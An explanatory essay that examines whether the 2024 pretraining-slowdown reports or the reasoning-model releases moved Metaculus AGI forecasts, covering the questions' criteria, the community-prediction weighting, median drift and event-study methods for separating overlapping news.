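# Which news moved AGI forecasts in late 2024 and early 2025: the pretraining slowdown or the reasoning models?

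## Pretraining, reasoning models and the news of September 2024 to March 2025

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) loosely means an AI system that could do most of the intellectual work people do. There is no agreed test for it, and in a forecast the term means only what is set out in the question's resolution criteria, the written conditions under which the question counts as answered. Much of the public discussion of when AGI will arrive relies on Metaculus, a website where anyone can register a forecast. Its headline figure, the community prediction, is a median of users' forecasts that gives more weight to newer ones.

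Between September 2024 and March 2025, two kinds of news reached forecasters at nearly the same time. From November, the press reported a slowdown in pretraining, until then the main way of improving language models, saying that new, larger runs had gained less than their developers had hoped. Over the same months, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, released reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Many people moved their AGI forecasts earlier during this period, even though the slowdown alone would seem to be a reason to move them later.

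In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Wiblin (2026) recalls that short forecasts spread through the AI world in late 2024 and early 2025, and he attributes this to o1 and o3, OpenAI's first reasoning models. He does not include the slowdown reports in his account of that shift. He puts the Metaculus date for AGI at July 2031 at the start of 2025 and at November 2033 when he recorded the episode in January 2026, so the enthusiasm did not last. But one reading at the start of 2025 can't show what had moved the date there. Someone looking back a year later, when the reasoning models had clearly succeeded, may well also underrate news that pointed the other way.

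### Why pretraining had supported early dates

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training program then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually comes next more probable. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. DeepSeek (2024), for example, reported training DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. The text supplies the correct answers, so nobody has to mark the model's predictions, which made the method easy to scale up.

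How much enlargement helps is the subject of the scaling laws, which go back to a paper that OpenAI published in 2020, according to Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall*, a newsletter article from the days of the slowdown reports. Models improve as their makers increase the size of the model, the amount of text and the amount of computation. In its simplest form the relation is a power law:

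$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_0}{C}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here $L$ is the model's average error in predicting the next token, $C$ is the computation spent on training, and $C_0$ and $\alpha$ are constants that researchers fit to past models. The exponent $\alpha$ is small. If it is 0.05, a round figure for illustration, ten times the computation cuts the error by about 11%, and cutting the remaining error by another 11% takes ten times more computation again. Diminishing returns are built into the formula, but it attracted forecasters because it made them predictable.

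Forecasters could use that predictability to estimate when AGI would arrive. Budgets and plans for data centres give some idea of how much computation developers will have in a given year, and the scaling law can be used to calculate a model's error from that computation. The law doesn't give the model's abilities, so people guessed those from the jumps they remembered, such as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Platformer judged that if the laws held for a few more generations, one of the big companies might plausibly build something like superintelligence. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic and a co-author of the 2020 paper, conceded in a podcast interview the same week that "nothing but inductive inference" supported the expectation that scaling would continue, though he thought it probably would.

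The argument fails if developers run out of training text before they run out of money, or if the error keeps falling but the abilities people care about stop improving with it. The slowdown reports were mostly about abilities. OpenAI employees had told The Information, a technology news outlet, that the company's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on its predecessor by far less than GPT-4 had on GPT-3. That is disappointing even if the error was still falling on trend, and the reports don't show whether it was. How much this should have changed anyone's AGI forecast depends on how much that forecast relied on pretraining alone.

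### What reasoning models added

Developers make a reasoning model by taking a pretrained large language model (LLM) and training it further with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. The model receives a problem with a checkable answer, such as one in mathematics or programming, and writes out a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. If the answer is right, the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make the steps that led to it more likely. Over many rounds, the model picks up habits that no one wrote down for it. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the post that accompanied the release of o1-preview, lists some of these habits: correcting mistakes, breaking hard steps into simpler ones, and trying another approach when the current one fails.

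Such a model also improves when it thinks longer at the time of use, either by generating more text before its final answer or by making many attempts and choosing among them. In OpenAI's tests on the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students, GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model, solved 12% of the problems on average. The full o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% when OpenAI took the consensus of 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function picked from 1,000. The rise from 12% to 74% came from both better training and longer thinking, since OpenAI ran o1 at its highest setting for thinking time. The gains beyond 74% required no further training of o1 itself.

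A developer pays for training once but pays for thinking time on every question. Wiblin, drawing on analyses by the philosopher Toby Ord, now attributes more than two-thirds of the reasoning models' improvement to thinking time, and he regards that as closer to a one-off gain than to a trend. He adds that it was hard to see early on how much of the improvement came from training and how much from thinking time, so a forecaster in December 2024 could reasonably have read all of it as the start of a new trend.

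OpenAI had encouraged that reading by reporting that o1's performance rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and more thinking time, and that the constraints on scaling this approach "differ substantially" from those on pretraining. That claim probably mattered more for AGI dates than any exam score, because it offered a way to keep improving models without a larger supply of human text. In November, DeepSeek reported that its R1-Lite-Preview also scored higher on AIME as its chain of thought grew longer. In a talk quoted by Platformer, Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who worked on o1, said that letting an earlier poker program think for 20 seconds had helped it as much as making it 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. But poker is a closed game with a clear score, and nobody knew how much of the lesson would carry over to office work or laboratory research.

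Reasoning models still depend on pretraining. In its system card for o1, the safety document that accompanies a release, OpenAI (2024) reports that it pretrained the model on public, licensed and in-house data and used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach it to reason. DeepSeek (2025) likewise describes the reinforcement learning of DeepSeek-R1 as "post-training", the training that follows pretraining. A forecaster could therefore take the slowdown reports as bad news for reasoning models too, if weaker base models meant weaker reasoning models, or could decide that the base models were already good enough.

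### Ten events in under six months

| Date | Event | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI releases o1-preview | Reasoning |
| From 9 November 2024 | Slowdown reports: The Information, then Reuters and Bloomberg | Pretraining |
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek releases R1-Lite-Preview | Reasoning |
| 5 December 2024 | OpenAI releases the full o1 | Reasoning |
| 13 December 2024 | Ilya Sutskever speaks at NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference | Both |
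| 20 December 2024 | OpenAI announces o3 | Reasoning |
| 26 December 2024 | DeepSeek announces DeepSeek-V3 | Pretraining |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning |
| 31 January 2025 | OpenAI releases o3-mini | Reasoning |
| 27 February 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-4.5 | Pretraining |

The events are very unevenly spaced. The next event came eight weeks after the release of o1-preview, but only eleven days after the slowdown reports. In December four events fell within 22 days, so any measurement that spans more than about a week around one of them includes another. Statisticians call this confounding, which means that two possible causes occur together and the outcome alone isn't enough to separate their effects.

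Some events combined news about pretraining with news about reasoning models, so a reader who changed an AGI forecast afterwards could have been responding to both. Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left to start his own laboratory, told the NeurIPS audience that pretraining "will unquestionably end" because "we have but one internet", according to Reuters' *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says* (2024). He closed by forecasting superintelligent machines that reason. When o3 was announced, ARC Prize, which had tested it on its puzzle benchmark, called the result a genuine breakthrough in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). In the same post, it wrote that training a bigger version of the old architecture on more data "is not enough".

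The pretraining entries are also mixed. DeepSeek presented V3 as its "biggest leap forward yet", which does not suggest a slowdown. GPT-4.5 is harder to classify. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) calls the model "a step forward in scaling up pre-training", but Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*, identified it as Orion, the model in the slowdown reports, and judged that its capabilities already lagged those of competitors.

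Most of the dates come from the companies' own announcements, and outside sources confirm several. VentureBeat (2024) dates the livestream for the full o1 to 5 December, and *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Test of Time Paper Awards* (Belgrave, Fan and colleagues, 2024) lists Sutskever's session for Friday 13 December. *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s new o3 ‘reasoning’ models begin the ‘next phase’* (Goldman, 2024) covered o3 on the afternoon of 20 December, the last Friday before Christmas, when fewer forecasters than usual may have been online.

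Two dates are less certain. Platformer gives the order of the slowdown reports (The Information one week, Reuters and Bloomberg the next) but no calendar date, so 9 November could be off by a day or so. On 20 December, OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024) still described o3-mini as forthcoming, which is consistent with a release at the end of January but doesn't establish the day.

### Four explanations for the earlier dates

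The slowdown reports may have had no effect. Someone who already believed that AGI would come from reasoning models, or who distrusted press reports based on anonymous employees, had no reason to change their forecast in November. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted "There is no wall" that same week, and Platformer, which thought the reports technically accurate, said there might be more than one way to reach AGI. If this explanation is right, the community prediction should stay the same in the days after 9 November and move only when news about reasoning models arrives.

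Possibly the slowdown reports did push dates later, but the reasoning news outweighed them. Each kind of news would then have its own loading, or the amount a given forecast moves per unit of that news, and the published date would show only the combined effect. If the date ends up twelve months earlier, reasoning models may have moved it twelve months earlier while the slowdown reports did nothing, or they may have moved it eighteen months earlier while the reports moved it six months later. A shift towards later dates in mid-November, followed by a larger shift towards earlier ones, would suggest the second case.

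Another possibility is that forecasters expected both the slowdown and the reasoning models. A forecast that already allows for a piece of news moves only in response to the surprising part, and much of this news had been previewed. Willison (2024), in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, mentions that rumours of o1-preview had circulated under the code name "strawberry". OpenAI published the full o1's scores in September, twelve weeks before it released the model. DeepSeek promised open models when it released R1-Lite-Preview, and it delivered them in January. The slowdown reports gave readers a fair idea of GPT-4.5 more than three months ahead. Even the exact day of an announcement can mislead, since Willison, in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V3-Base*, was writing about V3's published files a day before DeepSeek announced the model. If this explanation is right, the community prediction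 should have moved little around the listed dates, and whatever moved it did so earlier or gradually. The explanation is weakest for o3, whose result surprised even ARC Prize, an organisation that specialises in measuring such systems.

Finally, the median may have moved because different people were forecasting. If five forecasters answer 2028, 2030, 2033, 2038 and 2045, the median is 2033. If excitement about a new model then brings in two more, who answer 2027 and 2029, the median moves to 2030 even though none of the original five has changed their mind. Metaculus strengthens this effect by giving newer forecasts more weight, so people who join after a big announcement count for more than those who last forecast months before.

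## What the Metaculus AGI questions ask and how their medians move

Important news can leave a median unchanged if the news has little to do with what the question requires. Metaculus has two main questions on the date of AGI, with very different criteria. On 4 November 2025, the page for Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) gave November 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI system and June 2033 for the first "general" one. Both dates come from the same website on the same day, so most of the gap of more than five years presumably comes from the questions' wording. The AGI dates Wiblin cited, July 2031 and November 2033, fit the general AI question but would be several years too late for the weak AI question.

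### The weak AGI question

An early version of the weak AGI question, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, defines AGI as a single software system that meets four criteria, all of them easy for a typical college-educated person:

- It reliably passes a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a program from a person by conversing with it. The test has to be of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for conversation programs.
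- It scores at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas. These are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that readers resolve by common sense. If the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big, which of the two is too big?
- It reaches the 75th percentile of human students on the full mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admissions test (a score of 600 in 2016). It has to work from images of the exam pages, and its training data may include fewer than ten SAT exams.
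- It learns the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the standard controls, and explores all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

The system also has to be "unified", which rules out four specialised programs behind one interface. It should be able to explain its reasoning on an exam problem, for example, or report its progress while it plays.

News about pretraining is most relevant to the Turing test, because a model learns to sound like a person mainly from human text. But the big developers generally train their chatbots to say they are chatbots, and neither the slowdown reports nor o1 changed that. Performance on the Winograd schemas also depends mostly on pretraining, but ordinary chat models already scored close to 90% on such tests before o1, so neither kind of news could matter much there.

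News about reasoning models is most relevant to the SAT requirement. A model that solves 74% of AIME problems, as o1 did, should not struggle with school algebra. The remaining obstacles are reading the page images and the limit on SAT exams in the training data. That limit is hard to meet for any model trained on a large part of the web, because the developer would have to show that nearly all the published exams had been removed.

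*Montezuma's Revenge* is unlike the other tests. The player has to do many things in the right order before the game gives any reward, and the system gets less than 100 hours to learn this from the screen. OpenAI had trained o1 to solve problems with checkable answers, which is a rather different skill. Longer thinking might help a system plan its route through the rooms, but o1's results in mathematics are weak evidence that it would. A larger pretraining run might also help a little if the text included guides to the game.

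Because one system has to pass everything, the arrival date can be no earlier than the last of the four dates:

$$T \geq \max(T_{\text{Turing}},\ T_{\text{Winograd}},\ T_{\text{SAT}},\ T_{\text{Montezuma}})$$

If a forecaster expects the Atari game to be the last criterion met, news that brings the SAT date forward by two years should not change the forecast. At least one trader reasoned along these lines on *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a market that opened when the Metaculus date was 18 October 2025. The trader bet against arrival because of the Atari game and the requirement for a unified system. This gave the Metaculus criteria more weight than they had in the market's own rules, which relied on the agreement of industry experts.

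Nobody knows how many forecasters read the criteria that closely. Those who do should have reacted only mildly to o3. If the weak AGI date jumped anyway, it was probably because many people use the question as a general gauge of AI progress.

The question's resolution rules add some uncertainty. It resolves when someone demonstrates such a system, or when its developers state confidently and credibly that an existing system could meet the criteria. In a dispute, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote. The official date is the day the system was first described publicly, which could be long before the vote, so a forecaster may reasonably leave some probability on dates that have already passed.

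### The general AI question

The general AI question sets a higher standard. Its tasks need only be "completable by at least some humans", according to *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on Manifold, a play-money prediction market. The Turing test lasts two hours, and participants can exchange text, images and audio. It is adversarial, so the judges have instructions to ask interesting and difficult questions. The other criteria cover robotic assembly, knowledge and programming. The system should also be able to report its progress and identify objects while it assembles a model, according to Matuschak's public notes, which quote the criteria of both questions.

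Reasoning news should matter most for the programming test, since a developer can check a program by running it and reward the model based on the result. The knowledge test depends more on pretraining, because a model can't work out a fact that wasn't in its training data. Both kinds of news matter for the two-hour Turing test, because judges who ask hard questions will expose a system that can't reason, and probably also one that knows little about human life.

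Neither kind of news is much evidence about robotic assembly, which requires hardware, fine motor control and training data that doesn't exist as text. If robotics is the last criterion to be met, both the slowdown reports and o3 should have left the general AI date roughly where it was. But some forecasters expect capable AI systems to speed up research in every field, including robotics, so for them a breakthrough in mathematics or programming would bring progress in robotics sooner too. A large change in the general AI date after o3 would therefore suggest that forecasters expected this acceleration or weren't considering the robotics criterion.

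### Other wordings

A question about the slowdown itself should reflect the reports more clearly than a question about the date of AGI. Metaculus' *Will AI capabilities plateau with the next generation* comes closest. It has a separate forecast for each of three upcoming models, so the probabilities don't have to add up to 100%. A copy stored in January 2025 shows 20% for Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus, 18% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2 Ultra and 9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.

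The spread is hard to explain by pretraining alone. A general shortage of training text would affect all three companies, so the gap between 9% and 20% probably reflects views about particular developers, or different people answering each part. The title is also about capabilities, not how a developer achieves them, so someone who thought pretraining had stalled but OpenAI would rescue GPT-5 with reinforcement learning could give a low number without contradicting themselves. The question separates news about pretraining from news about reasoning models better than an AGI date does, but not completely.

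Markets on the release date of GPT-5 are a different kind of measure. On Manifold and Polymarket the forecast is the price, as *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024) points out, so a single well-funded trader can change it within minutes. A disappointing training run should push the expected release later, and OpenAI did eventually release Orion as GPT-4.5 rather than GPT-5. But a company can also delay a model because it is short of chips or wants more safety testing, or it can give the name to a different model. A later release date is therefore ambiguous evidence of trouble with pretraining, and even weaker evidence about AGI.

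Metaculus also has a question on parity between human and machine intelligence, judged by an adversarial test. If a question like that asks for the probability of parity by a fixed year, it becomes hard to interpret once the forecast nears 100%, because good news can barely raise it. Suppose a forecaster at 95% learns something that is twice as likely if parity arrives in time than if it doesn't. The odds double from 19 to 1 to 38 to 1, and the probability rises to 97.4%. The same news would take someone from 50% to 67%. Equally strong bad news would lower the 95% forecast to 90.5%, so at that level a slowdown moves the forecast about twice as far as a breakthrough does. That difference is only about two percentage points, which a few forecasters could cause by accident.

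### How Metaculus combines the forecasts

On a question about a date, a forecaster submits a whole probability distribution: so much chance of arrival by 2028, so much by 2030, and so on. Metaculus keeps only the latest forecast from each person and ranks these from oldest to newest. It then gives the newer ones more weight. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* gives the weight as $e^{\sqrt{t}}$, though it describes $t$ as counting one person's successive forecasts, whereas Metaculus counts across people. With $N$ standing forecasts, the combined distribution is

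$$F(d) = \frac{\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n F_n(d)}{\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n}, \qquad w_n = e^{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $F_n(d)$ is the probability that forecaster $n$ assigns to AGI arriving by date $d$, and $n = N$ is the newest forecast. The published date is when $F(d)$ reaches 50%.

The weights fall more steeply than the square root makes it seem. For $N = 1{,}500$, about the size of the AGI questions, each step back from the newest forecast reduces the weight by roughly 1.3%, and the reductions compound.

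| Newest forecasts, out of 1,500 | Share of the total weight |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3% |
| 10 | 12% |
| 39 | 41% |
| 52 | 50% |
| 100 | 74% |
| 250 | 97% |

On a question with 1,500 forecasters, the 52 newest forecasts hold half the weight, and the oldest 1,000 together hold less than 0.1%. This agrees with the rule of thumb on the Metaculus help page that about $\sqrt{N}$ people (here 39) need to forecast or update to change the community prediction substantially. The median date therefore mostly reflects the newest hundred or so forecasts.

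The published date can therefore lag well behind the news. After an announcement such as o3's, it moves only when people return to the site and enter new forecasts. If ten different people do so each day, half the weight turns over in about five days. At two a day it takes nearly four weeks, and other announcements may have followed by then. The pages show how many people have ever forecast, but not how many returned to revise. Between the stored copies from July 2025 and August 2025, the number of forecasters on the weak AGI question rose from 1,663 to 1,674. That is only eleven newcomers in roughly a month, not counting revisions by earlier forecasters.

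*Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* looks for such a lag by checking whether yesterday's change in a forecast helps predict today's, which it shouldn't if forecasters take in news at once. The post's writer admits to updating slowly, especially on questions they seldom follow, and to updating when a question reaches the front page, usually toward the crowd's forecast. Metaculus sorts its questions by activity, so a burst of forecasts can attract more forecasts. This second wave may look like a response to new information when it is actually a response to the first wave.

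Copying the displayed forecast slows the response further. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) argued that the scoring rules then in use rewarded people for entering the community's average on questions they knew nothing about, and that people who do this seldom update. Metaculus has since replaced its points system, so the incentive may be weaker now. Anyone who still copies the forecast adds weight to the date already shown, so other people's revisions move it less.

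Newcomers can have the opposite effect. Imagine 1,500 forecasters whose combined distribution gives a 30% chance of AGI by the start of 2030 and 50% by the start of 2033. A new model makes the headlines, and 52 people join who give 70% by the start of 2030. They make up 3.4% of the forecasters but hold just under half the weight. The combined chance of AGI by the start of 2030 becomes

$$0.505 \times 30\% + 0.495 \times 70\% \approx 50\%$$

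and the published date moves three years earlier.

Forecasters can also move the median without changing their forecasts. Metaculus lets users "reaffirm" a forecast by entering the same values again. *Now you can reaffirm your predictions*, a Metaculus post, explained that reaffirming has no effect on a person's score but should improve the aggregates, which weight recent forecasts more heavily. If the optimists reaffirm after a big announcement and the sceptics don't, the median date moves earlier. Bots don't contribute to this effect, since Metaculus excludes them from its aggregates by default.

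The published date moves even in a quiet week. Copies of the weak AGI question gave 17 October 2027 on 30 October 2025 and 10 November 2027 five days later. The page had 565 comments both times, so apparently no one had commented on the change. On this evidence, a change of three or four weeks is too small to attribute to any particular event.

### Why dates slip when nothing happens

Suppose a forecaster gives a 3% chance that AGI will arrive in the next three months. The three months pass and it doesn't arrive. The forecaster has learned nothing else, so the sensible thing is to remove that 3% and scale up the rest:

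$$F_{\text{new}}(d) = \frac{F(d) - 0.03}{0.97}$$

The new median is the date at which $F_{\text{new}}(d) = 0.5$, which requires $F(d) = 0.03 + 0.485 = 0.515$. So the new median is the old 51.5th percentile, which is a later date. This happens every quarter, so the median drifts later even without bad news.

In the simplest case, a forecaster always gives AGI a 3% chance of arriving in the next quarter if it hasn't arrived yet. The median wait is then always about 23 quarters, or 5.7 years, so the median forecast date moves one day later for each day that passes.

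With a less regular distribution, the drift depends on how thinly the forecaster has spread the probability around the median. In one copy of the weak AGI question on Metaculus, the 25th percentile is December 2025, the median is November 2027 and the 75th percentile is June 2032. On average, one percentage point covers about four weeks between the 25th percentile and the median, and a little over two months between the median and the 75th percentile. Moving 1.5 points along this distribution would therefore shift the median by about six weeks to a little over three months.

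This drift affects what counts as a reaction to news. From September 2024 to March 2025, a date that drifted at the pace of the calendar would have slipped by six months. If the published date stayed the same, forecasters had in effect become six months more optimistic. If it slipped by six months, drift alone may explain the change, and blaming the slowdown reports would be a mistake. In a later period, the weak AGI date slipped by five months in four and a half months, from 10 November 2027 in the copy of 4 November 2025 to 11 April 2028 in a copy from 20 March 2026. That is close to what drift alone could produce, although forecasters may have had other reasons.

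Drift is uneven because probability assigned to dates that have passed stays in a forecast until the forecaster updates it. Metaculus does withdraw old forecasts automatically, by default after 10% of a question's lifetime, but that is 18 years for the weak AGI question, which opened in 2020 and is due to close in 2200. Someone who last forecast in June and returns in December because of o3 will correct for six months of waiting and react to o3 in the same update. The correction pushes the date later and o3 presumably pushes it earlier, so the recorded change is the difference between them and makes o3 look less influential than it was.

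### Dating the stored pages

Much of the evidence about past medians comes from copies of the question pages saved by web archives and other services. Each copy has a storage date, but the service may have saved an older, cached version of the page. The content can therefore be older than the storage date, though not newer, and dating it more precisely requires evidence from the page itself.

The number of forecasters is the most useful clue to the age of a copy's content, because it normally only grows. The copy of the weak AGI question with the median of 12 November 2027 has a storage date in November 2025, but its content is almost certainly older than July 2025. It shows 1,516 forecasters, and the July 2025 copy already had 1,663. Its lower quartile is 12 December 2025, and by July the lower quartile was already two weeks later than that. The copy of 4 November 2025 gives a median only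 two days earlier, but this match is a coincidence. The general AI question has a similar case. A copy that Metaculus pages supplied to an archive in November 2025 shows 1,421 forecasters and a median of 29 November 2031, while the page of 4 November 2025 shows about 1,800 forecasters and a median of June 2033.

Metaculus released a rewritten version of its site in autumn 2024, in the middle of the period that matters here. A rewrite can change who counts as a forecaster, so it is safer to compare forecaster counts from copies of the pages that are either all from before the change or all from after it. By late October 2025 the pages also rounded the count to "1.7k", and they still showed that figure in March 2026. The number of comments rose from 565 to 592 over those months, so it is the better guide for that period.

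Banners also suggest that the 20%, 18% and 9% may date from October 2024, before the slowdown reports, in which case they can't show how anyone reacted to those reports. The January 2025 copy of the plateau question has a banner announcing the rewritten site, and the same banner appears on another Metaculus page stored on 9 October 2024. By 27 December, a stored copy of nikos's *More Is Probably More* (2023), an article on the site, had a different banner, which invited readers to forecast 2025 with the news outlet Vox. Metaculus could have shown different banners on different pages, so this is a reason to be cautious about the figures, not proof of their date.

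Metaculus's own history of each question, with a time for every change, would make most of this reconstruction unnecessary. It would have to be the history of the community prediction, because Metaculus retired another aggregate, the Metaculus Prediction, in November 2024, the month of the slowdown reports. That aggregate gave more weight to forecasters with better records. Records of individual forecasts would be even more useful, because they would show whether the people who moved a date were newcomers or had revised an earlier view. With them, a researcher could also try a method like the one in *Kairosis* (2024), which combines forecasts using change point detection, a statistical search for the moments when a series shifts.

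## How an event study separates overlapping news

An event study estimates the effect of a piece of news from the change in a price or forecast over a short period around the news, called the event window. Economists use the method mostly on financial markets, where thousands of people trade on news within minutes. Metaculus medians respond far more slowly, and the AI news of late 2024 came in clusters, so the method needs adapting before it can be used on forecasts of AGI dates.

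The closest existing study, *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), measured how US government bond yields changed around the release of new AI models. A renamed version, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, last revised July 2026), also sorted the releases by how forecasts on the general AI question changed around them. The same method works when the outcome is a forecast.

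### From a date to an estimate

The researcher starts by dating the event, ideally to the moment when people learned the news. Andrews and Farboodi took most dates from the developers' own websites, but they still had to use judgement. In the July 2025 version of their paper, they dated o1 to its full release on 5 December 2024. A year later, they changed the date to 12 September, when OpenAI released o1-preview. They also moved Grok 1.5, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, from 28 March to 15 May 2024. For AGI forecasts, September is the better date for o1, because OpenAI published the full model's scores then.

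The researcher then chooses a window, from $b$ days before the event to $s$ days after it. The window starts before the event because news may leak early. Andrews and Farboodi mention that METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had access to a version of GPT-4.5 seven days before the public did. The British and American AI safety institutes tested o1 before its release.

The researcher then subtracts the change that would have happened anyway:

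$$A_\tau = (m_{\tau+s} - m_{\tau-b}) - E$$

Here $m$ is the median date, $\tau$ is the day of the event, and $E$ is the change expected over a window of that length without any news. For an AGI date, $E$ is usually positive because of drift. If the median normally drifts one day later per day, and it moves only two weeks later over a six-week window, that counts as a four-week move towards an earlier date.

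The last step is to test whether a change of that size is unusual. Andrews and Farboodi drew as many random trading days as they had releases, calculated the average yield change around these placebo dates, and repeated this 5,000 times. The position of the real average among the 5,000 placebo averages gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if the releases had no effect. The calculation assumes that the release dates are as good as random. Andrews and Farboodi call this a strong assumption but think it is partly justified, because developers release models when the models are ready, whatever the bond market is doing.

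The placebo step is much weaker for a single event, such as the slowdown reports. A year has room for about eight separate windows of 30 trading days, so even if the real change exceeds all eight placebo changes, the p-value is one in nine, or 11%. One-week windows allow 52 comparisons and a p-value as low as about 2%. Overlapping placebo windows give more comparisons but little more information, since neighbouring windows share most of their days. The timing of events isn't random either, so a fair comparison for o3 would use the weeks before Christmas in other years.

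### Only the surprise moves a forecast

A good forecast already allows for the news that its author expects. Suppose a strong reasoning model would bring someone's AGI date forward by ten months, compared with a world in which no such model appears, and this person thinks there is an 80% chance of one appearing this winter. They should already have moved their date forward by about eight months. The release then moves it by the remaining two, and an event study can find only those two. If the winter passes without the model, the date moves back by eight months. (Median dates don't average quite so neatly, but the direction is right.)

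A small change in the forecast around a release doesn't show that the model was unimportant to it, because forecasters may have already expected the model. This is a particular problem for the full o1 and GPT-4.5, which earlier news had largely revealed, and much less of a problem for o3.

Expectations also complicate comparisons between the two kinds of news. If forecasters had half expected reasoning models to improve but had taken pretraining progress for granted, a pretraining slowdown would move their AGI dates more than an equally important advance in reasoning models. The event study would measure the surprise correctly but give the wrong ranking of how much the two developments mattered for AGI.

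### Wide windows and narrow ones

If few people update their forecasts each day, a short window misses most of the response. Suppose a Metaculus question has 1,500 forecasts and two people a day enter new ones. The new forecasts make up only about 8% of the total weight after three days and about 43% after three weeks. With ten people a day, they make up about 33% after three days and 94% after three weeks.

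Even a financial market can take more than three days to react to news. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, an extension of the bond study, Björkegren (2025) points out that the press attributed the sell-off of shares in the chip company Nvidia on 27 January 2025 to DeepSeek-R1, which had been released a week earlier. An event window that ended three days after the release would have missed the sell-off.

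A longer window lets in other news. Of the ten events between September 2024 and February 2025, these fall within one week or three weeks of each other:

| Event | Others within one week | Others within three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, 12 September | None | None |
| Slowdown reports, from 9 November | None | R1-Lite-Preview |
| R1-Lite-Preview, 20 November | None | Slowdown reports, full o1 |
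| Full o1, 5 December | None | R1-Lite-Preview, Sutskever's talk, o3, DeepSeek-V3 |
| Sutskever's talk, 13 December | o3 | Full o1, o3, DeepSeek-V3 |
| o3, 20 December | Sutskever's talk, DeepSeek-V3 | Full o1, Sutskever's talk, DeepSeek-V3 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 26 December | o3 | Full o1, Sutskever's talk, o3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 20 January | None | o3-mini |
| o3-mini, 31 January | None | DeepSeek-R1 |
| GPT-4.5, 27 February | None | None |

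xAI released Grok 3 ten days before GPT-4.5, and Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet three days before it. Both dates are in Andrews and Farboodi's sample. GPT-4.5 looks isolated here only because the list is short and leaves them out.

The slowdown reports probably offer the best chance of a clean measurement, because ten full days passed before DeepSeek's preview. If ten people a day entered new forecasts, those forecasts would hold about three quarters of the weight by then, and a strong reaction should be visible. If only two people a day did, their forecasts would hold less than a quarter. The news was also spread out, since Reuters and Bloomberg published their reports a few days after The Information.

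Andrews and Farboodi gave the same two reasons for a wider or a narrower window when they measured the forecast. They chose 15 trading days on either side of each event, about six weeks in all. That is reasonable for a sample that runs over three years, but in December 2024 every window includes most of the month's news.

### Using a second forecast

When no window is narrow enough to separate the two kinds of news, a second forecast that responds differently to them can help. The numbers in the example below are invented.

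Let $P$ be the amount of bad news about pretraining and $R$ the amount of good news about reasoning models, each in units of one typical surprise. One unit of $P$ moves the AGI date six months later, and one unit of $R$ moves it ten months earlier. A second question asks when a larger pretraining run will next produce a big improvement. It is sensitive to a plateau, so one unit of $P$ moves its date twelve months later, while one unit of $R$ moves it only two months earlier. These four numbers are the loadings. Over the period, the AGI date moves four months earlier and the plateau-sensitive date ten months later:

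$$6P - 10R = -4$$

$$12P - 2R = 10$$

Multiplying the second equation by five gives $60P - 10R = 50$. Subtracting the first equation leaves $54P = 54$, so $P = 1$ and $R = 1$. The slowdown moved the AGI date six months later, and the reasoning models moved it ten months earlier. The net change of four months does not reveal the six-month delay.

The AGI date alone doesn't determine $P$ and $R$. Its change of −4 months also fits $P = 0$ and $R = 0.4$, with no slowdown effect, or $P = 2$ and $R = 1.6$, with a slowdown effect of twelve months.

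The answer depends on the loadings. If the true loading of the AGI date on pretraining news is 3 instead of 6, the same observed changes give $P \approx 0.95$ and $R \approx 0.68$, and the slowdown effect falls from six months to about 2.8. Nobody knows the true loadings, so a researcher would have to estimate them from other episodes or try a range of plausible values.

The requirement is a little less demanding than it seems, because only the ratios matter. Let $x$ be the slowdown's effect on the AGI date and $y$ the effect of the reasoning news, both in months. In the original example, the plateau-sensitive date responds twice as strongly as the AGI date to pretraining news and a fifth as strongly to reasoning news:

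$$x + y = -4$$

$$2x + 0.2y = 10$$

These give $x = 6$ and $y = -10$ again, and we don't have to decide how large one unit of news is. If an event brings only one kind of news, both forecasts respond to the same thing, so we can measure one of the ratios. The release of o1-preview might have given us the ratio for reasoning models if someone had recorded both forecasts before and after it.

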